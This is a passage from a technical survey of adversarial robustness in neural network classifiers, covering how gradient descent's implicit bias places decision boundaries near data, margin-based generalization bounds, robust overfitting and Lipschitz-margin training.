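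Gradient flow doesn't find this network. Let m be the number of examples and p the largest absolute inner product between two of them. If m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), then at every KKT point there is a single vector z, proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ, that flips the sign of the output when subtracted from any positive example or added to any negative one. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m)/s, where s is the rarer class's share of the examples.

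The KKT conditions make each unit's weights a combination of training inputs, wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢσᵢⱼxᵢ, where σᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j is on at example i and 0 if it is off. (Exactly at the threshold, it can be anything in between.) The proof then has three steps for a positive example:

1. Every training example has a logit margin of exactly 1, so the output has to fall by only 1 to reach the boundary.
2. Subtracting z lowers the input to every unit with a positive outgoing weight. In the product of wⱼ with Σ yᵢxᵢ, each training input contributes d from its product with itself, and its products with the others can cancel at most mp, which is less than d.
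3. For the same reason, subtracting z raises the input to every unit with a negative outgoing weight. Some of these units may be off, but the KKT conditions limit how far below their thresholds they can be. The first part of z brings them all to their thresholds, and the rest increases their combined effect by 2. They can't all be too weak for this, because they have to give the negative examples a margin of 1.

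The output therefore drops from 1 to −1 or lower. For orthogonal inputs, with a third as many examples as dimensions and classes of equal size, these inequalities limit the length of z to about 8.7, and moving about half that far is enough to reach the boundary. This limit is the same in every dimension, whereas the robust network's radius grows in proportion to √d, from 25 in 10,000 dimensions to 250 in a million.

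The vector z depends only on the data, so the same z works for every width and every initialization that lets training fit the examples. Similarly, one adversarial perturbation in practice often works against a network on many images or against several networks.

The theorem's main weakness is its limit on the number of examples. In 10,000 dimensions, it allows up to 3,333 orthogonal inputs. But random inputs have inner products of around 100 or more, which reduces the limit to about a dozen. With so few examples, the bound on z is no longer clearly smaller than 25. Vardi and colleagues extended the result to larger datasets in which few enough examples have the smallest margin, but one can't tell in advance whether training will meet this condition.

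Their experiments went well beyond the limit. They trained two-layer networks on random inputs with random labels in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions). At least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest, and one shared perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the network's predictions on all of those examples. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. Training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in ordinary training.

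### Good generalization with a nearby boundary

The theorem covers only training examples, and random labels have no pattern to learn. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limitations by assuming that the data form k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Each example is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise, and all the examples in a cluster share a label. The training set needs at least about k(ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster, and the number of examples can be much larger than d.

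With high probability, every KKT point then classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of length at most proportional to √(d/k) flips nearly all of these classifications. A two-layer network with one unit per cluster would be equally accurate and withstand perturbations of length √d/8. The bias that prevents overfitting therefore also leads to a boundary close to the data.

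A linear classifier with weights Σ yμ/d, summed over the cluster centres μ, shows how the boundary can end up close to the data. Its score is about ±1 at each centre and its weight vector has length √(k/d), so its boundary is about √(d/k) away. With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the centres are about 141 apart, but the boundary is only about 10 from each. A network with one unit per cluster is sensitive to one direction at a time, whereas the linear classifier is sensitive to all 100 at once. Frei and colleagues proved that KKT networks have the same weakness as the linear classifier, even though they aren't linear.

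If the clusters in this data are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule, which Yang and colleagues used to show that robust classifiers can exist, is as accurate as the trained network and withstands larger perturbations, of size proportional to √d. The data therefore allow a more distant boundary than the one training finds.

These results concern very high dimensions. If the noise is as large as the theorem allows, even two clusters with orthogonal centres satisfy its assumptions only above about 1.4 million dimensions. With less noise, the required dimension is much lower.

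### Feature averaging

The KKT theorem describes where training ends but not what the units learn along the way. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that when the initial weights are small, ReLU units learn the average of their class's cluster centres instead of individual centres. The result would correspond to the network with one unit per class in the table above.

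Averaging begins while the weights are still tiny. The output is close to zero everywhere, so every example has about the same influence on the updates. A ReLU unit with a positive outgoing weight turns toward the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. Each example pulls equally hard however well it already matches the unit's direction, so the unit ends up pointing toward the middle of the positive class. The weights grow large enough to fit the labels only after this.

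In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for ordinary gradient descent with a finite number of steps. When only the first layer of their two-layer network is trained, every positive unit's weights become nearly proportional to the sum of the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative units. The trained network has nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy for perturbations on the order of √(d/k), where d is the input dimension and k is the number of clusters. The proof requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which is 10 billion for ten clusters, though they don't claim this is necessary. They saw the same averaging in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

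More detailed labels can prevent averaging. If the network learns to predict which cluster an example comes from, and its cluster probabilities are then combined into the two original classes, the resulting classifier is provably robust to perturbations proportional to √d. The labels alone don't guarantee this robustness. Li and colleagues constructed another network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but still fails under perturbations of order √(d/k), so gradient descent's implicit bias must favour the robust solution when training uses these labels.

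### When the same bias favours a distant boundary

Min and Vidal showed that changing the activation could have a similar effect without extra labels. Their units, called polynomial ReLU or pReLU, compute

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. With p = 1, it is ReLU. With p = 3, an input poorly aligned with w has much less effect on the output, and it also changes the unit's weights less during training. A unit that starts slightly closer to one cluster centre than to the others can therefore keep turning toward that centre.

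The preference for small weights also shows why p matters. Suppose that a class has 25 clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1, and define a unit's size as the length of its incoming weights times the absolute value of its outgoing weight. The smallest possible ‖θ‖² is twice the total size of the units. Separate units need a total size of 25 to give every centre an output of 1, whatever the value of p. A single unit pointing toward the average of the centres has a cosine of 1/5 with each one, so it needs a size of 5ᵖ, which is 5 for ReLU, 25 for p = 2 and 125 for p = 3. Small weights therefore favour averaging with ReLU, but favour separate units when p is 3 or more. The convergence theorem still applies at these larger values of p because the networks are also homogeneous.

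Min and Vidal studied K clusters with centres of length 1 and little noise. They proved that a perturbation of length about 1/√K, or 0.1 for 100 clusters, can make the averaging classifier fail, while the classifier with separate units withstands perturbations up to about √2/2, or 0.71. The centres are √2 apart, so 0.71 is half the distance between them, and no classifier can withstand larger perturbations for clusters on both sides of a boundary.

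This proof covers classifiers that Min and Vidal wrote down explicitly. They had only a partial proof that training reaches these classifiers, which they supported with experiments on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) report in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds a robust solution with pReLU.

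pReLU helped on real images, but it is less clear why. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks with 500 units to tell whether an MNIST digit is odd or even. Larger values of p gave higher robust accuracy and slightly higher clean accuracy. But the units didn't learn individual digits, although the theory suggests they would, and pReLU also helped when the network had to name the digit, a task without built-in subclasses. If p is too large, the outputs and gradients vanish for almost every input and training stalls.

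### The right boundary, reached slowly

Even when training leads to the best boundary, it can take a very long time to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied perhaps the smallest case that isn't linear, with one input value, two training examples and two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

The examples are x = −1 with a negative label and x = 1 with a positive label, so the best boundary is at zero, a distance of 1 from each. Once the loss is low enough for both predictions to be correct, gradient flow converges to this boundary. Ordinary gradient descent with a small fixed step size does too, but for almost every starting point the boundary's distance from zero shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

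After each unit has specialized in one example, the boundary lies at

x = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights and is almost never zero, so the boundary can only get closer to zero if the denominator grows. The denominator grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Halving the boundary's distance from zero therefore requires doubling ln t, which means squaring the number of steps. If the boundary takes 1,000 steps to reach a given distance, it takes a million to reach half that distance and a trillion to reach a quarter.

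In simulations with a standard random initialization, 2,368 of 10,000 runs learned to classify both examples correctly. The constant terms started at zero, so the boundary in each successful run started at the best position. Training first moved the boundary away from that position and then slowly brought it back. In about 10% of the successful runs, the numerator approached a value of at least 1. For those runs, getting within 0.01 of the best distance would require a denominator of about 100 and more than 10⁴³ steps.

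The slow convergence rate matters mainly for the last few percent of the approach to the optimum, although Smorodinsky and colleagues call it prohibitive. The median value of the numerator's limit is about 0.38. With their step size of 0.05, the denominator would be about 12 after a million steps, which leaves a gap of about 3%. Slow convergence is therefore a much smaller problem than the one Vardi and colleagues identified, where the solution that gradient descent converges to has a boundary close to the data.

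Lyu and Li found some benefit from very long training on MNIST. After 10,000 epochs with a constant learning rate, a convolutional network's normalized margin was about 0.00018. Increasing the learning rate as the loss fell raised the margin to about 0.0012, with a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. They also measured noticeably larger ℓ2 distances on both training and test images. Mickisch and colleagues saw average distances fall, but over just 40 epochs of ordinary training, so the two results are compatible.

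### Adam and Muon favour other margins

Developers usually train large language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, or with Muon, a newer method that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that these optimizers also lead to KKT points of a maximum-margin problem, but the measure of weight size in that problem is different for each optimizer.

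| Optimizer | Size of the weights in the margin problem |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 norm of all the weights together |
| Adam | ℓ∞ norm, the largest single weight |
| Muon | Largest spectral norm of any layer's weight matrix |

These norms apply to the weights, not to changes in the input. Adam's preference for a large ℓ∞ margin therefore doesn't imply robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations.

The choice of norm can change which network has the larger margin. In the example with 10,000 orthogonal inputs, we can compare an averaging network, which has one unit per class, with a network that has one unit per example. Neither has constants, and copying units makes them equally wide. The averaging network's normalized margin is about 71 times as large as the other's in gradient descent's norm and 5,000 times as large in Adam's, but the two margins are equal in Muon's. This suggests that Adam might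 encourage averaging more strongly than gradient descent, and Muon less. The comparison is only an illustration, because the theorem requires smooth networks, which excludes ReLU.

The theorem also assumes that the learning rate decays, that the direction of the weights converges to a direction with a positive margin, and that Adam runs without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. Gronich and Vardi tested the theorem by training two-layer networks to separate odd from even digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent achieved the largest ℓ2 margin and Muon the largest spectral margin. Adam and a related method that uses only the signs of the averaged gradients achieved the largest ℓ∞ margins. The pattern was the same with ReLU units. Gronich and Vardi didn't measure distances to the decision boundary, and they left the effect on adversarial robustness as an open question.

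### How much applies to deep networks?

The convergence theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky covers networks of any depth, including convolutional ones, and extends to more than two classes. It excludes many common designs because constant terms in later layers break homogeneity. This limit may not matter much in practice, since the normalized margin also kept rising in Lyu and Li's experiments with a convolutional network that had such terms, and later work has extended the theory to some networks that aren't homogeneous.

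The theorem doesn't describe the decision boundary at a KKT point of a deep network. The proofs by Vardi, Frei, Li and their colleagues all concern two-layer networks and nearly orthogonal examples or clusters. Centred MNIST images roughly form nearly orthogonal clusters, since images of the same digit tend to be strongly correlated and images of different digits much less so.

Li and colleagues looked for feature averaging in deeper networks by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained only two new final layers. With two labels, the units' weights lined up about equally with the average features of all five classes in their group, whereas with the original ten labels, each set of units lined up mostly with the average features of one class. They also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and MNIST,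 and those trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-group task than those trained with two, as the theory predicts.

However, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks train with all ten labels, and Xu and colleagues still measured 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 for one such network. Merging labelled classes therefore can't explain why these networks' boundaries are so close to the data. Li and colleagues conjecture that deep networks also combine many smaller, individually robust features into one that is easy to disturb. If so, training with labels for parts of objects should improve robustness, and they cite earlier experiments in which it did.

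## Why do margin-based generalization bounds say little about robustness?

Theorists are interested in the normalized margin mainly because it appears in generalization bounds, theorems that put an upper limit on how often a trained classifier is wrong on new inputs. In the best-known bound for deep networks, large normalized margins on the training examples imply few mistakes on new inputs. But the bound only covers new inputs that an attacker hasn't altered.

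### The spectrally normalized bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved the bound for networks with weight matrices A₁, …, A_L, trained on n examples drawn independently from any distribution. With probability at least 1 − α over the choice of training examples, every such network and every threshold γ > 0 satisfy

error on new inputs ≤ (share of training examples with a logit margin of at most γ) + Õ(‖X‖₂ R ln(W)/(γn) + √(ln(1/α)/n)).

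The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The other parts are:

- γ, a threshold that one can choose freely. A higher threshold counts more training examples as failures but shrinks the term that contains R.
- ‖X‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖₂/n is B/√n.
- W, the largest number of values in the input or any layer.
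- √(ln(1/α)/n), an allowance for an unlucky choice of training examples.
- R, the spectral complexity, which measures the size of the weights.

For a ReLU network, the simplest version of R is

R = (∏ ‖Aᵢ‖_σ) × (Σ (‖Aᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖_σ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here ‖Aᵢ‖_σ is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, and ‖Aᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of its rows, each of which holds one unit's incoming weights. The general version of the bound allows row lengths to be measured from a reference matrix instead of from zero. For residual networks, the natural reference is the identity matrix, which leaves a layer's input unchanged.

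The bound would be false without the normalizing factor R. Scaling up the last layer enlarges the logit margins without changing any prediction, so an unnormalized bound could shrink toward zero for any network that fits its training data, however many mistakes it makes on new inputs. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives this as the reason for normalizing. In the actual bound, R grows by the same factor as the margins, so scaling up the last layer does not lower the bound.

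Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with random ones. The network trained on random labels performed at chance on new images. The two networks had similar logit margins on their training images, but after normalization the margins were clearly larger for the network trained on correct labels. Normalized margins were even larger on MNIST, an easier dataset.

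However, the bound is usually far too high to be a useful limit on the error rate. Take a ten-layer network in which every weight matrix has perpendicular rows of length 3, with 1,000 rows in each of the first nine layers and ten in the last. The product of the spectral norms is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and the other factor in R is about 27,000, so R is about 1.6 billion. With 50,000 training images of length 30 and a threshold of 10, the term containing R is about 22 million, even without the logarithms, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Mouton notes that generalization bounds for deep networks are generally too loose for practical use, and cites work suggesting that they can't be tight without strong assumptions about the data.

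### Two classifiers that agree on all the data

Even a tight bound on the error rate would leave robust accuracy open, because a classifier can behave in any way at all on inputs that never occur. Suppose that every input is (1, 0) in the positive class and (−1, 0) in the negative class, and compare two classifiers:

f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + 100x₂.

The second coordinate is always zero, so f and g give the same score to every input that can occur. Both classify all of these inputs correctly, with a logit margin of 1. But each input is at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the boundary of f and 1/√10,001, or about 0.01, from the boundary of g. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy is 100% for f and 0% for g.

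The bound does distinguish f from g, since R is 1 for f and about 100 for g. But the term containing R shrinks like 1/√n, so 10,000 times as many training examples give g the same guarantee as f. More data can therefore make the bound on g's error arbitrarily small without moving g's boundary. Frei and colleagues' theorem about clustered data shows that gradient descent can produce networks like g.

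### The distance that the layer norms guarantee

One could reply that R is larger for g because g has a steeper slope. A layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of its spectral norm, and ReLU units don't stretch it at all, so the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A large normalized margin therefore implies some distance to the boundary. Bartlett and colleagues go further and describe the margin as "nothing more than the distance an input must traverse before its label is flipped".

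In the ten-layer network above, the product is 59,049. By the Lipschitz inequality, a logit margin of 10 guarantees an ℓ2 distance of at least 10/(√2 × 59,049), or about 0.00012. Changing a single colour value by one step out of 255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.0039, which is 33 times as far, so the guarantee doesn't cover even the smallest change an image file can record.

The product is so large because it multiplies the layers' maximum stretches, even when different layers stretch different directions the most. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9. But together the layers multiply both inputs by 0.3, so the product overstates the slope by a factor of 30.

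Luo and colleagues describe Virmaux and Scaman's estimate of this effect. If each layer stretches one direction much more than any other, and these directions are random and independent from layer to layer, then the product for L layers is too large by a factor of about π^(L−1). The table applies this estimate to layers with a spectral norm of 3.

| Layers | Product of norms | Distance guaranteed by a logit margin of 10 | Product divided by π^(L−1) |
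|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.79 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.029 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.00012 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 0.000000002 | 1.2 |

On this estimate, the guarantee becomes useless as depth increases, even though the slope hardly changes. Trained layers violate the independence assumption, so the true factor could be much smaller. Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so the gap is hard to measure in large networks.

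Bartlett and colleagues tested whether predictions are easier to change for images with small logit margins. When they added uniform random noise at a scale of 0.15 to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, the prediction changed in 5.86% of cases, compared with 0.04% for images with large margins. The logit margin was a good guide to the effect of random noise. But random noise rarely follows the direction in which the boundary is closest, so the test doesn't show that the images with large margins were far from the boundary.

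### Bounds on robust error

A guarantee about robust accuracy has to cover every point within the perturbation budget ε of each new input. The natural quantity for this is the robust margin, the smallest logit margin within that budget. It is positive exactly when the input is correctly classified and lies farther than ε from the decision boundary.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, give a bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − α,

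robust error on new inputs ≤ (share of training examples with a robust margin of at most γ) + 2ℜ + 3√(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, and ℜ is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. To define it, let h(xᵢ) be a classifier's loss at the worst point within the budget around training example i. Give each example a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, and find the classifier whose losses best match the signs. Then

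ℜ = the average, over random signs, of the maximum over classifiers of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ).

If a class of classifiers can match almost any pattern of signs, a low training loss is weak evidence about new examples. The ordinary Rademacher complexity is defined the same way, except that it uses the loss at the unchanged input.

For a two-class linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights, as Khim and Loh (2018) also show in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*. Yin and colleagues used this to calculate how much an ℓ∞ attacker adds to the complexity of the margins. For inputs with d values and weight vectors with an ℓ2 norm of at most 1, the attacker adds at most ε√(d/n), and the total complexity is at least a constant times this amount. If the ℓ1 norm of the weights is at most 1, the attacker adds at most ε/√n, whatever the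 dimension.

For images, the dependence on dimension adds little to the complexity. With 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255 and 50,000 examples, ε√(d/n) is about 0.008. The length of an image also grows with the number of pixels, so the ordinary complexity can be as high as B/√n, or about 0.13 for images of length 30. At that value, the attacker adds only about 6%. The bound loosens more because robust margins are smaller than ordinary ones. A smaller threshold γ is then needed to avoid counting too many training examples as failures, and the complexity is divided by γ.

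Robust margins are also hard to compute for deep networks. Khim and Loh avoid the problem by assuming a stronger attacker, who can choose a different perturbation for each path through the network. The loss under this attacker is easier to analyse and is never less than the true robust loss. Yin and colleagues use a different upper bound on the robust loss, for networks with one hidden layer. These results bound the robust error, but *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that they don't bound the gap between robust training and test accuracy, because they apply to a substitute for the robust loss. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) describes the bounds available at the time as vacuous in many settings.

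A later bound by Xiao and colleagues, which *S2O* (2026) uses as the basis for a training method, applies directly to the robust loss of deep networks. It closely resembles a standard margin bound, except that robust margins replace ordinary margins and the limit on input length rises from B to B + ε. For images of length 30 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, that limit rises by less than 2%, so nearly all the difference from the standard bound comes from the robust margins. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also replaces ordinary margins with robust ones, for networks that classify graphs.

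The bound of Xiao and colleagues still contains the product of the spectral norms, so it is very large for the ten-layer network above. Better proofs can't remove this product without further assumptions. Yin and colleagues showed that if the only restriction on the networks is that the product is at most r, the adversarial complexity of the networks' margins is at least a constant times r(‖X‖₂/n + ε√(d/n)).

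### How much more data does robustness take?

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In its Gaussian model, each input is a d-dimensional vector equal to its class mean plus noise. The two class means are θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4).

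Suppose each input has 10,000 values, each with a class average of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner flips the signs of the training inputs from the negative class, averages all the inputs to get a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of w·x. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.5 can lower the margin by up to 0.5 times the ℓ1 norm of w.

| Training examples | Average margin on new inputs | ℓ1 norm of w | Typical ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
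|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 40,700 | 0.25 | Over 99.9% | About 0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 21,500 | 0.46 | Nearly 100% | 29% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 15,100 | 0.66 | Nearly 100% | Over 99% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 11,700 | 0.86 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

One example is enough to train an accurate classifier, because the noise in w largely cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 products. The noise doesn't cancel in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up absolute values, so an attacker can exploit all of it. More examples average out the noise in w, which moves the boundary away from the data while the average margin stays at 10,000.

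Schmidt and colleagues showed that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for robust accuracy. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/ln d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half or more, which is roughly no better than always predicting the same class. In a million dimensions, with the noise scaled up to match, the simple learner would need about ten times as many examples as in the table.

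How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, as a rough model of the nearly black-and-white images in MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes any small perturbation, and it needs no more data than an ordinary classifier. This may help explain why adversarial training reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, a network that fitted its perturbed training images almost perfectly had a robust accuracy of 47% on test images, although its clean accuracy was about 87%.

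Two results from 2026 may seem to contradict the claim that robustness takes more data. Both concern the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed in the worst case is proportional to this dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) shows that the same is true of robust learning by training many classifiers on resampled data and taking a vote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) shows that the best possible data requirements for ordinary and robust learning differ by at most a constant factor.

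These results hold for the worst possible data, whereas Schmidt and colleagues chose data that make ordinary learning exceptionally easy. Linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so ordinary and robust learning both require thousands of training examples in the worst case. In the example above, an accurate classifier needs only one, and a robust classifier needs about ten.

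Voting matters because the combined classifier doesn't have to belong to the original class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that for some classes, minimizing the robust loss on the training data can fail no matter how much data there is. Deep networks can fit random labels on whole datasets, so their VC dimension is too high for either 2026 result to give a useful guarantee.

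### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training can go on too long. In standard training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off even after the network fits every training image. When Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with a budget of 8/255, its robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. The same thing happened on other datasets and with other budgets:

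| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

Early stopping gave ordinary adversarial training most of the improvement reported for newer training methods. TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust accuracy, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, about the same as ordinary adversarial training with early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, penalties on the weights and data augmentation didn't improve on early stopping, but adding unlabelled images sometimes did. The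 lowest errors are slight underestimates, because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop.

Robust overfitting is hard to reconcile with any argument from training margins, including robust margins. Late in training, the falling loss means that the network is generally getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but it is getting worse at resisting attacks on new images. A bound can be consistent with this only if its complexity term is large or grows during training. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* reports that newer methods reach robust accuracies of about 80% on training images and 60% on test images. That gap is much smaller than the one between 96% and 47% that Yin and colleagues cite for an earlier network, but it is still large.

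Recent theory explains parts of this gap. *Does Order Matter* (2026) considers regression with noisy labels and squared loss. If the noise has variance σ², the function has Lipschitz constant K and the training loss on unchanged inputs is T, then

robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√T + Kε)².

With σ² = 0.25, T = 0.01, K = 2 and ε = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.21. A smooth function that fits noisy labels too closely must therefore have a robust gap. But the lower bound is largest when ε is zero, where it describes ordinary overfitting, so it doesn't explain why the gap is so much wider under attack.

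*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on signal strength and perturbation size, a two-layer vision transformer can overfit, reducing its robust training loss almost to zero, and still have a small robust test error. This result no longer holds with larger perturbations.

Many bounds also depend on network size in a way that experiments don't support. *Concave Certificates* (2026) trained convolutional networks adversarially on 1,000 MNIST images and found that the gap between training and test accuracy didn't grow sharply with depth or width. The gap was larger for inputs with 196 values than for inputs with 3,136. Yin and colleagues had found on MNIST that the gap grew with the number of input values, so that number alone doesn't determine the gap.

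### When would an output margin be informative?

An output margin is informative about robustness if it accounts for every point within the perturbation budget ε. Proving that an image's robust margin is positive also proves that the image is more than ε from the decision boundary, without the need for a generalization bound.

One can extend the result to new images by using images that were not used to train or choose the network. The share of these images with a provably positive robust margin is an unbiased estimate of the share among new images from the same source. With 10,000 held-out images, the estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true share with at least 95% confidence, however large the network is. This avoids the complexity term, but the proofs have to succeed on most of the images.

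A Lipschitz constant can provide these proofs directly from the logit margin. If K is the constant for the whole logit vector in the ℓ2 norm, then

robust margin ≥ m(x) − √2Kε.

With a margin of 10 and a budget of 0.5, the right-hand side is about 9.3 when K = 1 but about −41,700 when K = 59,049, which is too low to guarantee anything.

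## When does a logit margin guarantee a distance?

A logit margin guarantees a useful distance to the decision boundary when the network's Lipschitz constant is known and small. Networks trained in the standard way rarely meet this condition. Without a known constant, a large margin doesn't indicate how robust the network is, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. One remedy is to reduce the constant during training while enlarging the margins. Another is to build the network from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs.

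### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, put the guarantee into the loss. Let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the logit vector. By the Lipschitz inequality, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than c can change a correct prediction if the logit margin is at least √2cL. The user chooses c, and each training step then does the following:

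1. Compute the logits for a batch of images.
2. Estimate L from the current weights.
3. Add √2cL to every logit except that of the correct class.
4. Compute the loss from the adjusted logits and update the weights, taking into account that L depends on them too.

Suppose the logits are 7, 4 and 1, the first class is correct, L is 4 and c is 0.5. The third step adds 2.83 to the other two logits, making them 6.83 and 3.83. The correct class's probability drops from 95% to 53%, so the loss remains high even though the original prediction was confident. Training can lower the loss by increasing the margin or reducing L. If an image's guaranteed radius is less than c, its adjusted margin is negative. Multiplying all the logits by 10 also multiplies L by 10, so the adjusted margin becomes ten times as negative.

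The method estimates a layer's constant by applying the layer and then its transpose to a random vector, rescaling the result and repeating. The vector gradually turns toward the direction that the layer stretches most. Weights change little between training steps, so one repetition per step is enough, and it takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

Tsuzuku and colleagues compared standard and Lipschitz-margin training on a small convolutional network. They also measured where the guarantee becomes loose, using the largest slopes they could find and the distances DeepFool found.

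| | Standard training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Median guaranteed ℓ2 radius | 0.012 | 1.02 |
| L divided by the steepest slope found anywhere | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Steepest slope anywhere divided by steepest slope near the image | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| DeepFool distance divided by the estimate from the nearby slope | 1.82 | 1.15 |

With standard training, the product of the three ratios is about 82, nearly all of it from the calculation of L. Lipschitz-margin training reduces the product to about 1.7. The median guaranteed radius of the network trained this way was slightly larger than the standard network's median DeepFool distance of 0.97.

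The method worked less well on a 16-layer residual network for SVHN. The median guaranteed radius was only about 0.029, yet the network kept 55% accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack with a budget of 0.5, compared with 21% for a network trained with ordinary weight decay. The attack ran for only 100 iterations, but the difference between 0.029 and 0.5 suggests the guarantee was very loose. Clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, and to 86% when Tsuzuku and colleagues changed some layers to get a median radius above 0.08.

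### Layers that can't stretch distances

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The simplest way to achieve this for a linear layer is to divide the weight matrix by the matrix's spectral norm. A matrix that scales two input directions by 3 and 0.1 then scales them by 1 and about 0.033. But a stack of such layers can shrink the differences between images until the logit margins are tiny. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

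Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep a weight matrix W orthogonal during training:

- **Penalty.** A term in the loss grows with the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. This pulls W toward orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it.
- **Parameterization.** A formula turns unconstrained numbers into an orthogonal matrix. For example, if Aᵀ = −A, then exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + … is orthogonal. With two inputs, A contains a single free number a, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle a.
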